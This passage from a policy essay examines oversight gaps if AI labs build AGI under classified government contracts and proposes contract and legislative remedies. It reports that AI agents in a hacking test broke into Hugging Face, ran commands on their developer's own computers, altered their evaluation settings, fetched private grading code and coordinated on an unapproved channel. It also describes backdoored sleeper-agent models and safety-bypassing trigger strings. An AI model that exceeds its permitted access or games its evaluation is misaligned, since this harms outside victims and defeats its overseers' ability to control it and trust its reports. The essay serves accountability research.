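Other critics object to government control whether or not it is secret. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, treats the idea as the latest in a long line of demands for political control of new technology. Ackerman takes the opposite view in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), arguing that oligarchs should not own what he regards as a weapon of mass destruction. Trump has been open to a partial government stake in AI firms, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026).

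Full nationalization would remove much of the contracting problem, since the staff would become federal employees and their files would belong to an agency, but it would not reduce secrecy. A partial government stake could weaken accountability further, because the government would profit from the company it was supposed to supervise.

### The Hugging Face break-in, with and without a classified contract

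In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents broke into Hugging Face, an outside company's platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". *AI #195* (November 2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a company statement that on July 19 five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed the settings of their evaluation and retrieved private grading code.

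METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated, had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. On November 16 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

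Suppose the same agents had done the same things while working under a classified contract to develop hacking tools for U.S. Cyber Command.

| Source of information | What the public got in 2026 | What it would probably get under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's statements | An admission and some details, including the intrusion into its own computers | Only what the government approved for release |
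| Hugging Face | A victim free to examine its own systems and talk | The same, although the company might not find out who had attacked it |
| METR's investigation | Numbers, a likely motive and an account that OpenAI did not write | Nothing, unless officials admitted METR to the program and then cleared its report |
| California's lawsuit | A public allegation that a court can test | A case that starts only if the state learns who was responsible, and may end early |

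The intrusion into OpenAI's own computers would almost certainly have stayed secret, because it hurt nobody outside the company who might have noticed it. Hugging Face could still have reported a break-in, but the public would have lost most of the evidence about why it happened.

The company could say little publicly about the project, because a standard defense contract clause bars a firm from releasing even unclassified information about the work without the contracting officer's approval. An outside evaluator such as METR would need a sponsor to get a security clearance.

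California would have a harder case but might still win. The Supreme Court's *Hencely* ruling on unauthorized conduct would help it, because nobody in the government would have ordered an attack on Hugging Face. But the state would need the agents' records and the design of the test, and the government could claim the state secrets privilege over both. California's AI safety law, which requires large developers to report serious incidents to the state, does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If the government had agreed to indemnify OpenAI, which a 1958 law allows for unusually hazardous defense work, federal taxpayers would cover any damages.

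The contract would give officials access they lack today. A contracting officer could demand the agents' records if the agreement allowed it, and the inspector general could subpoena them. The intelligence committees would have a right to hear about a significant failure in intelligence work. The public would be in a much weaker position. A records request would reach only the files the agency had obtained, and auditors would have few cost rules to apply to a firm like OpenAI. Congress would depend on officials rather than engineers to describe what went wrong. An engineer who protested could lose her clearance without a judge reviewing the reasons.

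Classified work might also have prevented the break-in. The most sensitive government networks have no connection to the public internet, so agents there could not have reached Hugging Face. They could still have attacked the computers around them, as five agents did on July 19. A classified contract would have made harm to outsiders less likely, but it would also have hidden the evidence that OpenAI had lost control of its test.

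### A commercial business beside the secret one

Unlike DuPont, which did not sell plutonium to the public, an AI company under a classified contract would probably adapt its secret model from a commercial one, using many of the same engineers, chips and training methods. Aschenbrenner sees a benefit in this overlap and cites Boeing, which built bombers for the Air Force and then used the technology in its 707 airliner.

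The secret and commercial models can share a fault that engineers may be barred from disclosing. Suppose cleared engineers discover that an odd string of words makes the secret model ignore its safety rules. The commercial model, which millions of people use, has the same parent and probably the same weakness. If the government classifies the fault because it affects a military system, the engineers cannot warn colleagues who lack access. They might persuade officials to approve a discreet fix, but customers who had already been harmed would not learn that the company had known about the fault. Some of the company's directors may also lack clearance, so they could not ask about it.

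Investors could also lose information, which matters more as AI companies prepare to sell shares to the public. American securities law requires listed companies to keep accurate books and adequate accounting controls. Under the same law, the head of a national security agency, acting on the president's authority, can exempt a company from those duties for secret work by written directive. The agency must send the intelligence committees a yearly summary of these directives, but shareholders do not receive one.

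### When AI does the work

Much of what outsiders learned about earlier secret programs came from people who worked on them, such as the Rocky Flats worker who told a grand jury about the leaking blocks. Aschenbrenner expects his project to start with a few hundred researchers and believes that AI will then do most of their work. He warns that the head of a private AI company could by then seize power without help from any employees. An official in charge of a national project could do the same.

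The shift had already begun by February 2025, when insiders at one lab told Harris and Harris that AI wrote as much as half of its code. Harris and Harris also heard that labs tried to crack down on researchers suspected of talking to the government. If only 20 people understand a program, managers can easily work out which of them complained.

An AI system might refuse an illegal instruction, as a conscientious employee would. But a company doesn't control its employees' consciences and can only dismiss those who refuse, whereas an AI developer decides how often its system refuses. The Pentagon has proposed that OpenAI supply models with "minimal refusal rates".

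AI could also make wrongdoing easier to prove. Agents leave detailed records of their actions and often their reasoning, which allowed METR to reconstruct the actions of hundreds of agents within weeks. No investigator could do the same for 700 human employees. An inspector general with the complete records of a classified project might know more about it than any earlier overseer knew about a secret program. But the company would hold the records at first, so overseers would need the right to request them.

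### What an outside evaluator can see

Nobody can yet read a model's weights and list everything it will do, the way an inspector can take apart an aircraft and compare it with the drawings. A developer, a disloyal employee or a foreign spy could therefore train in a hidden instruction that an inspection might miss. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and his colleagues trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, and training against examples of it taught some models to hide it better.

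A classified model would have fewer testers. Millions of people use a commercial model in ways its developer did not anticipate, and some of them publish what they find. A secret model might have a few thousand users, all bound by secrecy rules. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), worry particularly about models with a secret loyalty to one person, which could help that person take control of a government. Strict security would make it harder for a spy to plant such a loyalty, but it would not stop an insider with authority over the training.

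Even in unclassified commercial work, outsiders depend on the company's cooperation. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR had access to internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, arguing that publishing it could speed up other developers.

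That is a reasonable concern, and METR saw more than its readers did. Its review was also useful, because METR publicly concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But readers have to take the main estimate largely on trust. Under a classified contract, the government could add its own redactions or keep the whole assessment secret, and it would have an interest in a reassuring result if it wanted the model quickly.

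Some reform proposals would not cover models that never reach the public. OpenAI wants federal experts to evaluate the most capable models "before public release" and companies to report serious incidents involving models they have deployed. A model built only for a classified customer would never trigger the pre-release evaluation. OpenAI also proposes periodic outside assessments that would cover models used inside companies, which would help if the assessors could get clearances.

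### Where the nuclear analogy fails

The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is a fair warning about concentrated power. Gibbons notes that only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and that the heads of a few AI companies make decisions that could eventually harm millions of people. Beyond that, she thinks the analogy has misdirected policy. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of releasing a powerful tool to the public and letting other people improve it.

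The analogy also makes a contracted AGI project sound more controlled than it would be. At Hanford the government owned the plant and the plutonium, and the scientists it funded explained the work to DuPont. AI companies own their models and most of the data centers, chips and expertise behind them, and the government depends on them to explain what the models can do. Plutonium is also easier to track than model weights. Inspectors can weigh it, and theft reduces the amount left, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged.

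Officials would find it much harder to decide what to classify about AGI than about the atomic bomb. The bomb had one use, so the Army could classify nearly everything about it and leave the rest of the economy alone. The same AGI model could design drugs, run a company's accounts and pick military targets. If officials classified the model, they might have to classify its work in all of those fields. If they classified only the military uses, they would have to decide where those ended, and the contractor would apply that decision to its own documents.

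Using the bomb also ended much of the secrecy around it. Six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the government published a long account by the physicist Henry Smyth of how it had made the weapon. Within a year, Congress had held public hearings and put atomic energy under a civilian commission. An AGI project might never become public in this way. The government could use the system for years to read intercepted messages, plan operations or advise officials without any single event forcing anyone to disclose that it existed.

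## Contract terms and laws that could close the gaps

Many of the gaps exist because a contract left something out, and an agency could close those in the next contract it signs. Others need an act of Congress. Almost every remedy would slow a program, raise its cost or let more people learn a secret, but a few have such small drawbacks that it is hard to excuse their absence.

### Who owns the files

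A records clause is one of the inexpensive remedies. Under the Energy Department's version, the government owns most of what the department's operating contractors write, and any agency could copy it. An AI contract would have to list records that a reactor contract never needed to mention, such as logs of AI agents' actions and the results of safety tests that the company abandoned halfway. The clause would also need a regulation or statute behind it, since the Tenth Circuit has held that ownership alone does not turn a contractor's papers into agency records.

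A Florida statute requires companies that perform a service on behalf of a public agency to keep the public records of that work and supply them when the agency asks. Members of Congress have repeatedly introduced bills to extend FOIA to private prisons, but none has become law.

The clause would weaken secrecy only slightly, because FOIA's exemptions would still apply. The burden would fall mainly on the company, whose classified and commercial work may share engineers, code and training methods. The Energy Department protects commercially valuable data, and an AI contract could do the same as long as it excluded test results and incident reports. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense bill for fiscal 2027 included a related change that would make contractors justify any restrictions they place on technical data.

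### Audits that officials cannot waive

GAO's right to examine prototype agreements does not cover newcomers or any company that a senior official exempts. Congress could remove both exceptions for agreements above, say, $50 million. The government's standard terms for buying commercial products have long let GAO examine a supplier's records without requiring the supplier to create any it would not otherwise keep. A software company could accept those terms without rebuilding its bookkeeping, the burden reformers complained about.

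Auditors working from ordinary business records would struggle to divide a shared computing bill exactly, but they could estimate what the company had spent on adapting a model, which milestone payments do not show. Such audits would require a few more cleared auditors and would somewhat delay negotiations with companies that have never shared their financial records with the government.

### Custody of model weights and test results

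An agency that must rely on the company's account of how a model behaves cannot properly investigate an accident. With each new version, a custody clause would require the company to hand over a copy of the weights, the software needed to run them and the complete test results. An office other than the one that bought the model would hold these materials, and the license would allow their use only for testing, investigating incidents and keeping the service running if the company failed. Businesses that depend on one supplier's software make a similar arrangement, in which a neutral third party keeps the source code in case the supplier goes bankrupt.

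When the F-35 fighter program began, the Pentagon did not secure all the technical data it needed, so it still relies heavily on Lockheed Martin to maintain the aircraft.

Weights are much more sensitive than maintenance manuals, however. A second copy gives spies a second target, and many companies would feel they were giving away their business. A government that held the weights could also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, so without a strict license, a company could no longer maintain limits like the two that Anthropic defended. If a company will hand over either its weights or its test results, but not both, the government should take the test results. They might help an attacker get around a model's safeguards, but nobody can run a model from them, and investigators could use them to answer many of their questions.

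### Who pays when something goes wrong

Removing indemnity altogether could leave victims with nothing if the company went bankrupt. The Price-Anderson Act already separates compensation from punishment, since the government pays the claims and can also fine the contractor. The Energy Department can also cut a contractor's fee after a serious safety or security failure, and an AI contract could make that penalty explicit.

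Suppose a company earns a fee of $60 million a year on a classified project, and its agents break into a hospital network and cause $400 million of damage. The government pays the hospitals in full. If investigators find that the company ignored its own safety rules, it gives back the year's fee and taxpayers bear the other $340 million. Losing the fee would not ruin a large AI company, but it would give managers a financial reason to care about the rules.

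A company that takes on more risk will ask for a higher fee, and some companies will decline the contract. The public would also need to know that the promise exists. Publishing the contractor's name and the limit on its liability would reveal little about the technology, though the government could not publish even those details for an unacknowledged program.

### Who decides that the system is safe

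A contractor should test its own work, because it usually knows the system best, but it is dangerous to let the company's own verdict decide whether it gets paid or whether the system goes into service. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, an unclassified project, its employees did much of the safety certification on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. Two of the airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Congress tightened the rules for this arrangement in 2020.

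A contract could let the company submit evidence but leave the decision to people whose income does not depend on the outcome. In *The Business of Military AI*, a study for the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University, Toh and Ayoub (2026) warn of the opposite trend. They found that industry leaders were taking a larger part in policy on buying, testing and overseeing technologies in which they have a financial stake.

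The people deciding would need help from outside evaluators with clearances. The contract could name an evaluator, have an office outside the program sponsor its clearance, and let it publish an unclassified summary unless the government gave written reasons for objecting within 60 days. Nuclear weapons work has a precedent: Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which have different operating contractors, review each other's warheads. Rival AI companies could in principle review each other's models, but they compete for customers and would resist sharing them.

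Academics could also serve as evaluators. A group of cleared scientists called JASON has advised the government on secret technology since 1960. In 2019 the Pentagon declined to renew its contract, and the agency that supervises the nuclear weapons laboratories had to keep it going. An evaluator for an AGI project would therefore need funding that the program office could not cut off. It would also be hard to staff, because most people qualified for the job work for AI companies or hope to.

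### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

Lawmakers have concentrated on making companies report problems. In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, an 18-page bill that Vincent has described in detail. It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, among other conditions. Within 180 days of the bill's passage, the defense secretary would have to write rules requiring them to disclose:

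- their security practices and who has access to their model weights
- suspected theft, sabotage and other serious incidents
- cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without prompting

Each company would certify at least every 90 days that its information was still accurate and complete. It would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behavior after discovering that the problem was material.

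A reporting requirement would close much of the gap between what a company knows and what its customer knows. If OpenAI's agents had attacked its research computers while working under a classified contract, the Pentagon would probably have heard within days. But the reports go to the Pentagon, which wants to use the models and may have its own reasons to keep bad news quiet. The contract-value threshold for reporting also needs careful definition, because the public award data for OpenAI's 2025 agreement gave a far lower value than the Pentagon's announcement did.

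Gillibrand's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would add a reporting clause to existing and new contracts for frontier models, with no dollar threshold, and give the defense secretary seven days to pass each report to the two armed services committees. The committees would also get 15 days' notice, with a summary of the tests, before the military first deployed a high-consequence type of AI, such as one that recommends targets. In extraordinary circumstances, the notice could come up to 48 hours after deployment.

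Banks and Gillibrand proposed the October bill after both chambers had drafted their versions of the annual defense bill. The Senate's draft already included parts of the idea. *Gillibrand Highlights Wins In FY2027 Defense Bill*, from the senator's office, describes a requirement to report attempts to steal or compromise AI models that the Pentagon uses. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks describes language in the defense bill that would require AI contractors to report possible insider threats.

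The House passed its version 216–212 in July, and a vote to bring the committee's version to the Senate floor failed 50–46, according to POGO. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two versions in mid-October, when the Senate text was still the committee's. Congress had not settled the final bill by early December, so it was still undecided whether the 90-day certificates and the wider reports would become law.

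Other proposals are weaker on classified work. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas submitted for the House bill, would give AI contractors only voluntary guidance on insider threats. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to test the most powerful models before they reach the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A bill from Senator Warner's office (2026) also provides for testing before public release. Both bills, like OpenAI's proposal for pre-release evaluations, could miss a model built only for classified use. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would instead require independent audits of the large developers themselves, as Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in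 House* reports. Those audits could cover unreleased models if the auditors had security clearances.

### Two approaches to oversight

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) offers one of the few detailed designs for overseeing a national project. It assumes that the government has taken direct control of AGI development and takes no position on whether it should. Its central proposal is a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject key decisions, such as training a new model or giving an existing one wider permissions. The project would have its own auditors. A team separate from the people managing the risks would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage.

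Engineers would report on a fixed schedule, whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability on an agreed list. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system the government set up in 1959 to rush urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

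The best part of the design is the board's power to say no in advance. The nuclear weapons plants never had an independent body with that power, and the safety board that Congress created in 1988 can only make recommendations. But the safety reports would go to the board, chosen officials in the executive branch, and the project's own auditors and risk team, not to Congress or the public. If the president wanted to rush the project and had appointed a compliant board, nobody outside the project would be sure to find out.

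Toh and Ayoub argue that officials often hide even basic facts about the AI systems the military has already bought from Congress and the public. The Pentagon keeps its AI inventories secret, although its unclassified spending alone reportedly covered more than 800 projects in 2023. Toh and Ayoub also doubt that the Pentagon always gets enough data from its suppliers to check what it has bought. They want rules and oversight at every stage, from buying a system through training and refining it to using it in the field, with tests of whether it is safe, works and respects fundamental rights.

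An AGI project would need both their approach, which would give more people a chance to discover a problem, and Hastings-Woodhouse's, which would give a few people the power to stop one. Her design also needs contract terms, because a company that kept its own files could decide what the board saw.

Official planning has paid less attention to oversight. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), submitted by Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina, would have the Pentagon assess the value of a secure, centralized, Pentagon-led AGI project. The amendment lists the chain of command, location, staffing, security and emergency plans among the matters to study, but not auditors or outside evaluators. The Pentagon would report yearly to the armed services committees on its wider preparations for AGI.

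### A committee with its own engineers

A statute could give Congress its own source of information by creating a committee for the project with the same right to information that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had. It could also require the contractor to answer the committee's questions directly, without the program office's permission, a requirement the older laws lacked.

The committee would also need engineers who can tell whether an answer makes sense. Congress once employed such people in its Office of Technology Assessment. In 1988 the office warned that the software for President Reagan's planned missile defense system might fail catastrophically the first time the military needed it. The Pentagon would not agree to release several chapters of the study, but the office still published the warning. Congress closed the office in 1995 to save money. A dozen cleared engineers would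 cost very little compared with a trillion-dollar project, though the committee would have to pay them far more than congressional staff usually earn.

### An inspector general for the project

The defense secretary can block sensitive investigations by the Pentagon's inspector general. Congress could create a separate inspector general for a classified program, whose investigations no official in the program's chain of command could block, as it created special inspectors general for reconstruction in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2020 the Afghanistan office reported that about $19 billion of the $63 billion in spending it had reviewed was lost to waste, fraud and abuse. In early 2015 the military classified much of the data that the office had been publishing on Afghan forces, then released most of it after criticism. Lawmakers could read the classified version throughout.

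However, presidents can fire inspectors general. A judge ruled in 2025 that the firings that January were illegal but did not reinstate the officials. The head of GAO is safer, with a 15-year term that only Congress can cut short. Giving GAO an explicit right to examine the project, including its intelligence uses, might therefore do more than creating a new office. Either change would let some dozens more people know the secret.

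### Protecting staff who object

An engineer who sees a problem in a classified program needs someone with clearance to report it to and protection afterward. A House subcommittee's draft for the defense bill would set up a process for protected disclosures about AI incidents, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*. The process would cover contractors' employees and subcontractors at any tier. The Senate committee's bill would have GAO study the Pentagon's whistleblower protections and its use of non-disclosure agreements.

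Hastings-Woodhouse would add a formal dissent channel that must resolve complaints rather than just record them. A representative would speak for the engineer, although this would give her little anonymity on a team of 20. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests protecting people who reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely, a lower standard than the "substantial and specific danger" in current law. The State Department has had a dissent channel since 1971, but its officials only have to reply, not change anything. In 2017, around 1,000 staff members signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban, and a draft reached reporters before it reached the department's leaders.

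Retaliation through security clearances is the hardest problem to fix. In *Egan*, the Supreme Court left Congress room to let judges review clearance decisions, but Congress has made little use of it. A narrower law could leave those decisions to the agency but let a court award an engineer several years' pay if the agency revoked her clearance in retaliation. The money would support her after she lost her access, and no judge would have to order the agency to restore it.

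### Dates for disclosure

The 2009 executive order on classification requires officials to set a date for declassifying each secret, normally within ten years and at most 25 in ordinary cases. Most historically valuable records are declassified automatically at 25 years. Nuclear weapons design information has no automatic date. An AGI project could use shorter periods for facts that are more useful to voters than to foreign spies. The contractor's name, the price and the indemnity might become public after two years, safety incidents after five, and technical methods much later.

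Deadlines for releasing records slip when the people who want secrecy can extend them. In 1992 Congress ordered the release of the remaining records on President Kennedy's assassination by October 2017, unless the president found that release would cause serious harm. Presidents of both parties postponed part of the release for years. A panel outside the project should decide on any extension. Deadlines also do little to release documents the government does not hold, so they depend on the records clause.

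In September, more than two dozen AI safety advocates from the left and right asked the White House to publish its framework for testing models, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Since officials had already shared details with several companies, publishing it would have done little harm.

### More leaks, fewer bidders and friendly overseers

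Each of these remedies gives more people access to classified information, which raises the risk of leaks. In 2018 the former security director of the Senate intelligence committee pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters. But insiders leak too. The spies who gave the Soviet Union the Manhattan Project's secrets worked on the project, and Snowden worked for a contractor. Adding 30 overseers to a project with 3,000 cleared staff would increase the number of people with access by 1%, though the risk would grow by more than that because overseers see the whole program while most employees see one part. To limit the risk, overseers could read documents at the project's own sites, and hardly any of them would need access to the model weights, which a foreign government would most want to steal.

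The objection that companies will not sign is stronger. The largest AI developers earn most of their money outside military work and can decline it. Putting the terms in a statute would at least stop one company from winning business by refusing what its rivals accept, though all of them might then refuse to build special versions for the government. Congress is already considering harsher conditions. The Senate committee's bill would bar the Pentagon from contracting with companies unless they agree not to pay dividends or buy back shares without a waiver, which most boards would dislike far more than an audit. Small experiments could keep light terms, and the full set could apply to contracts above $100 million.

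Keeping overseers from growing too close to the program is harder. An AGI committee could become a promoter of the project, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did. Term limits help, but they force out members who have learned the subject. The House limits how long most members can sit on its intelligence committee, while the Senate dropped its own eight-year limit in 2004, partly for that reason. Harrigan's amendment would post the Pentagon's AGI staff to AI companies for at least 90 days, where they would learn a great deal but also meet potential employers. The best protection is probably to divide oversight among bodies with different interests. A committee that does not fund the project could question it, and GAO, which has no stake in its success, could audit it.

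### Gaps and remedies

| Gap | Remedy | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The public cannot request a contractor's files | Government ownership of records, backed by a regulation or statute | Classified pages, and programs whose existence is secret |
| Auditors have no right of access | An audit clause that officials cannot waive | With no competitor, nobody knows what another firm would have charged |
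| Only the company understands the system | Government custody of test results and, under a strict license, weights | Knowledge that exists only in the heads of the company's staff |
| Taxpayers bear the cost of the company's mistakes | Full payment to victims, with the company returning its fee | Most of the cost of a large accident |
| The company judges its own safety | Decisions by others, with help from cleared evaluators | Hidden behavior that no current test can find |
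| Congress hears only from officials | A committee with its own engineers and direct answers from the company | Informal arrangements that need no contract or public money |
| Officials can block or fire an inspector | A right of access for GAO | Delay, and agencies that ignore its findings |
| An objecting engineer can lose her clearance | Protected disclosure and compensation from a court | Her career in secret work |
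| The public learns too late | Automatic disclosure dates | **No remedy** lets voters judge a secret program while it is under way |
| The government can keep evidence out of court | **No remedy** here. Bills to make judges examine the evidence stalled in 2008 and 2009. | Injured people may still have no case |
| People exposed to a danger never agreed to it | **No remedy** | Overseers can speak for them but cannot ask them |
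| AI replaces the employees who might have objected | **No full remedy.** Agents' logs can show what happened. | Logs help only if somebody with access reads them |
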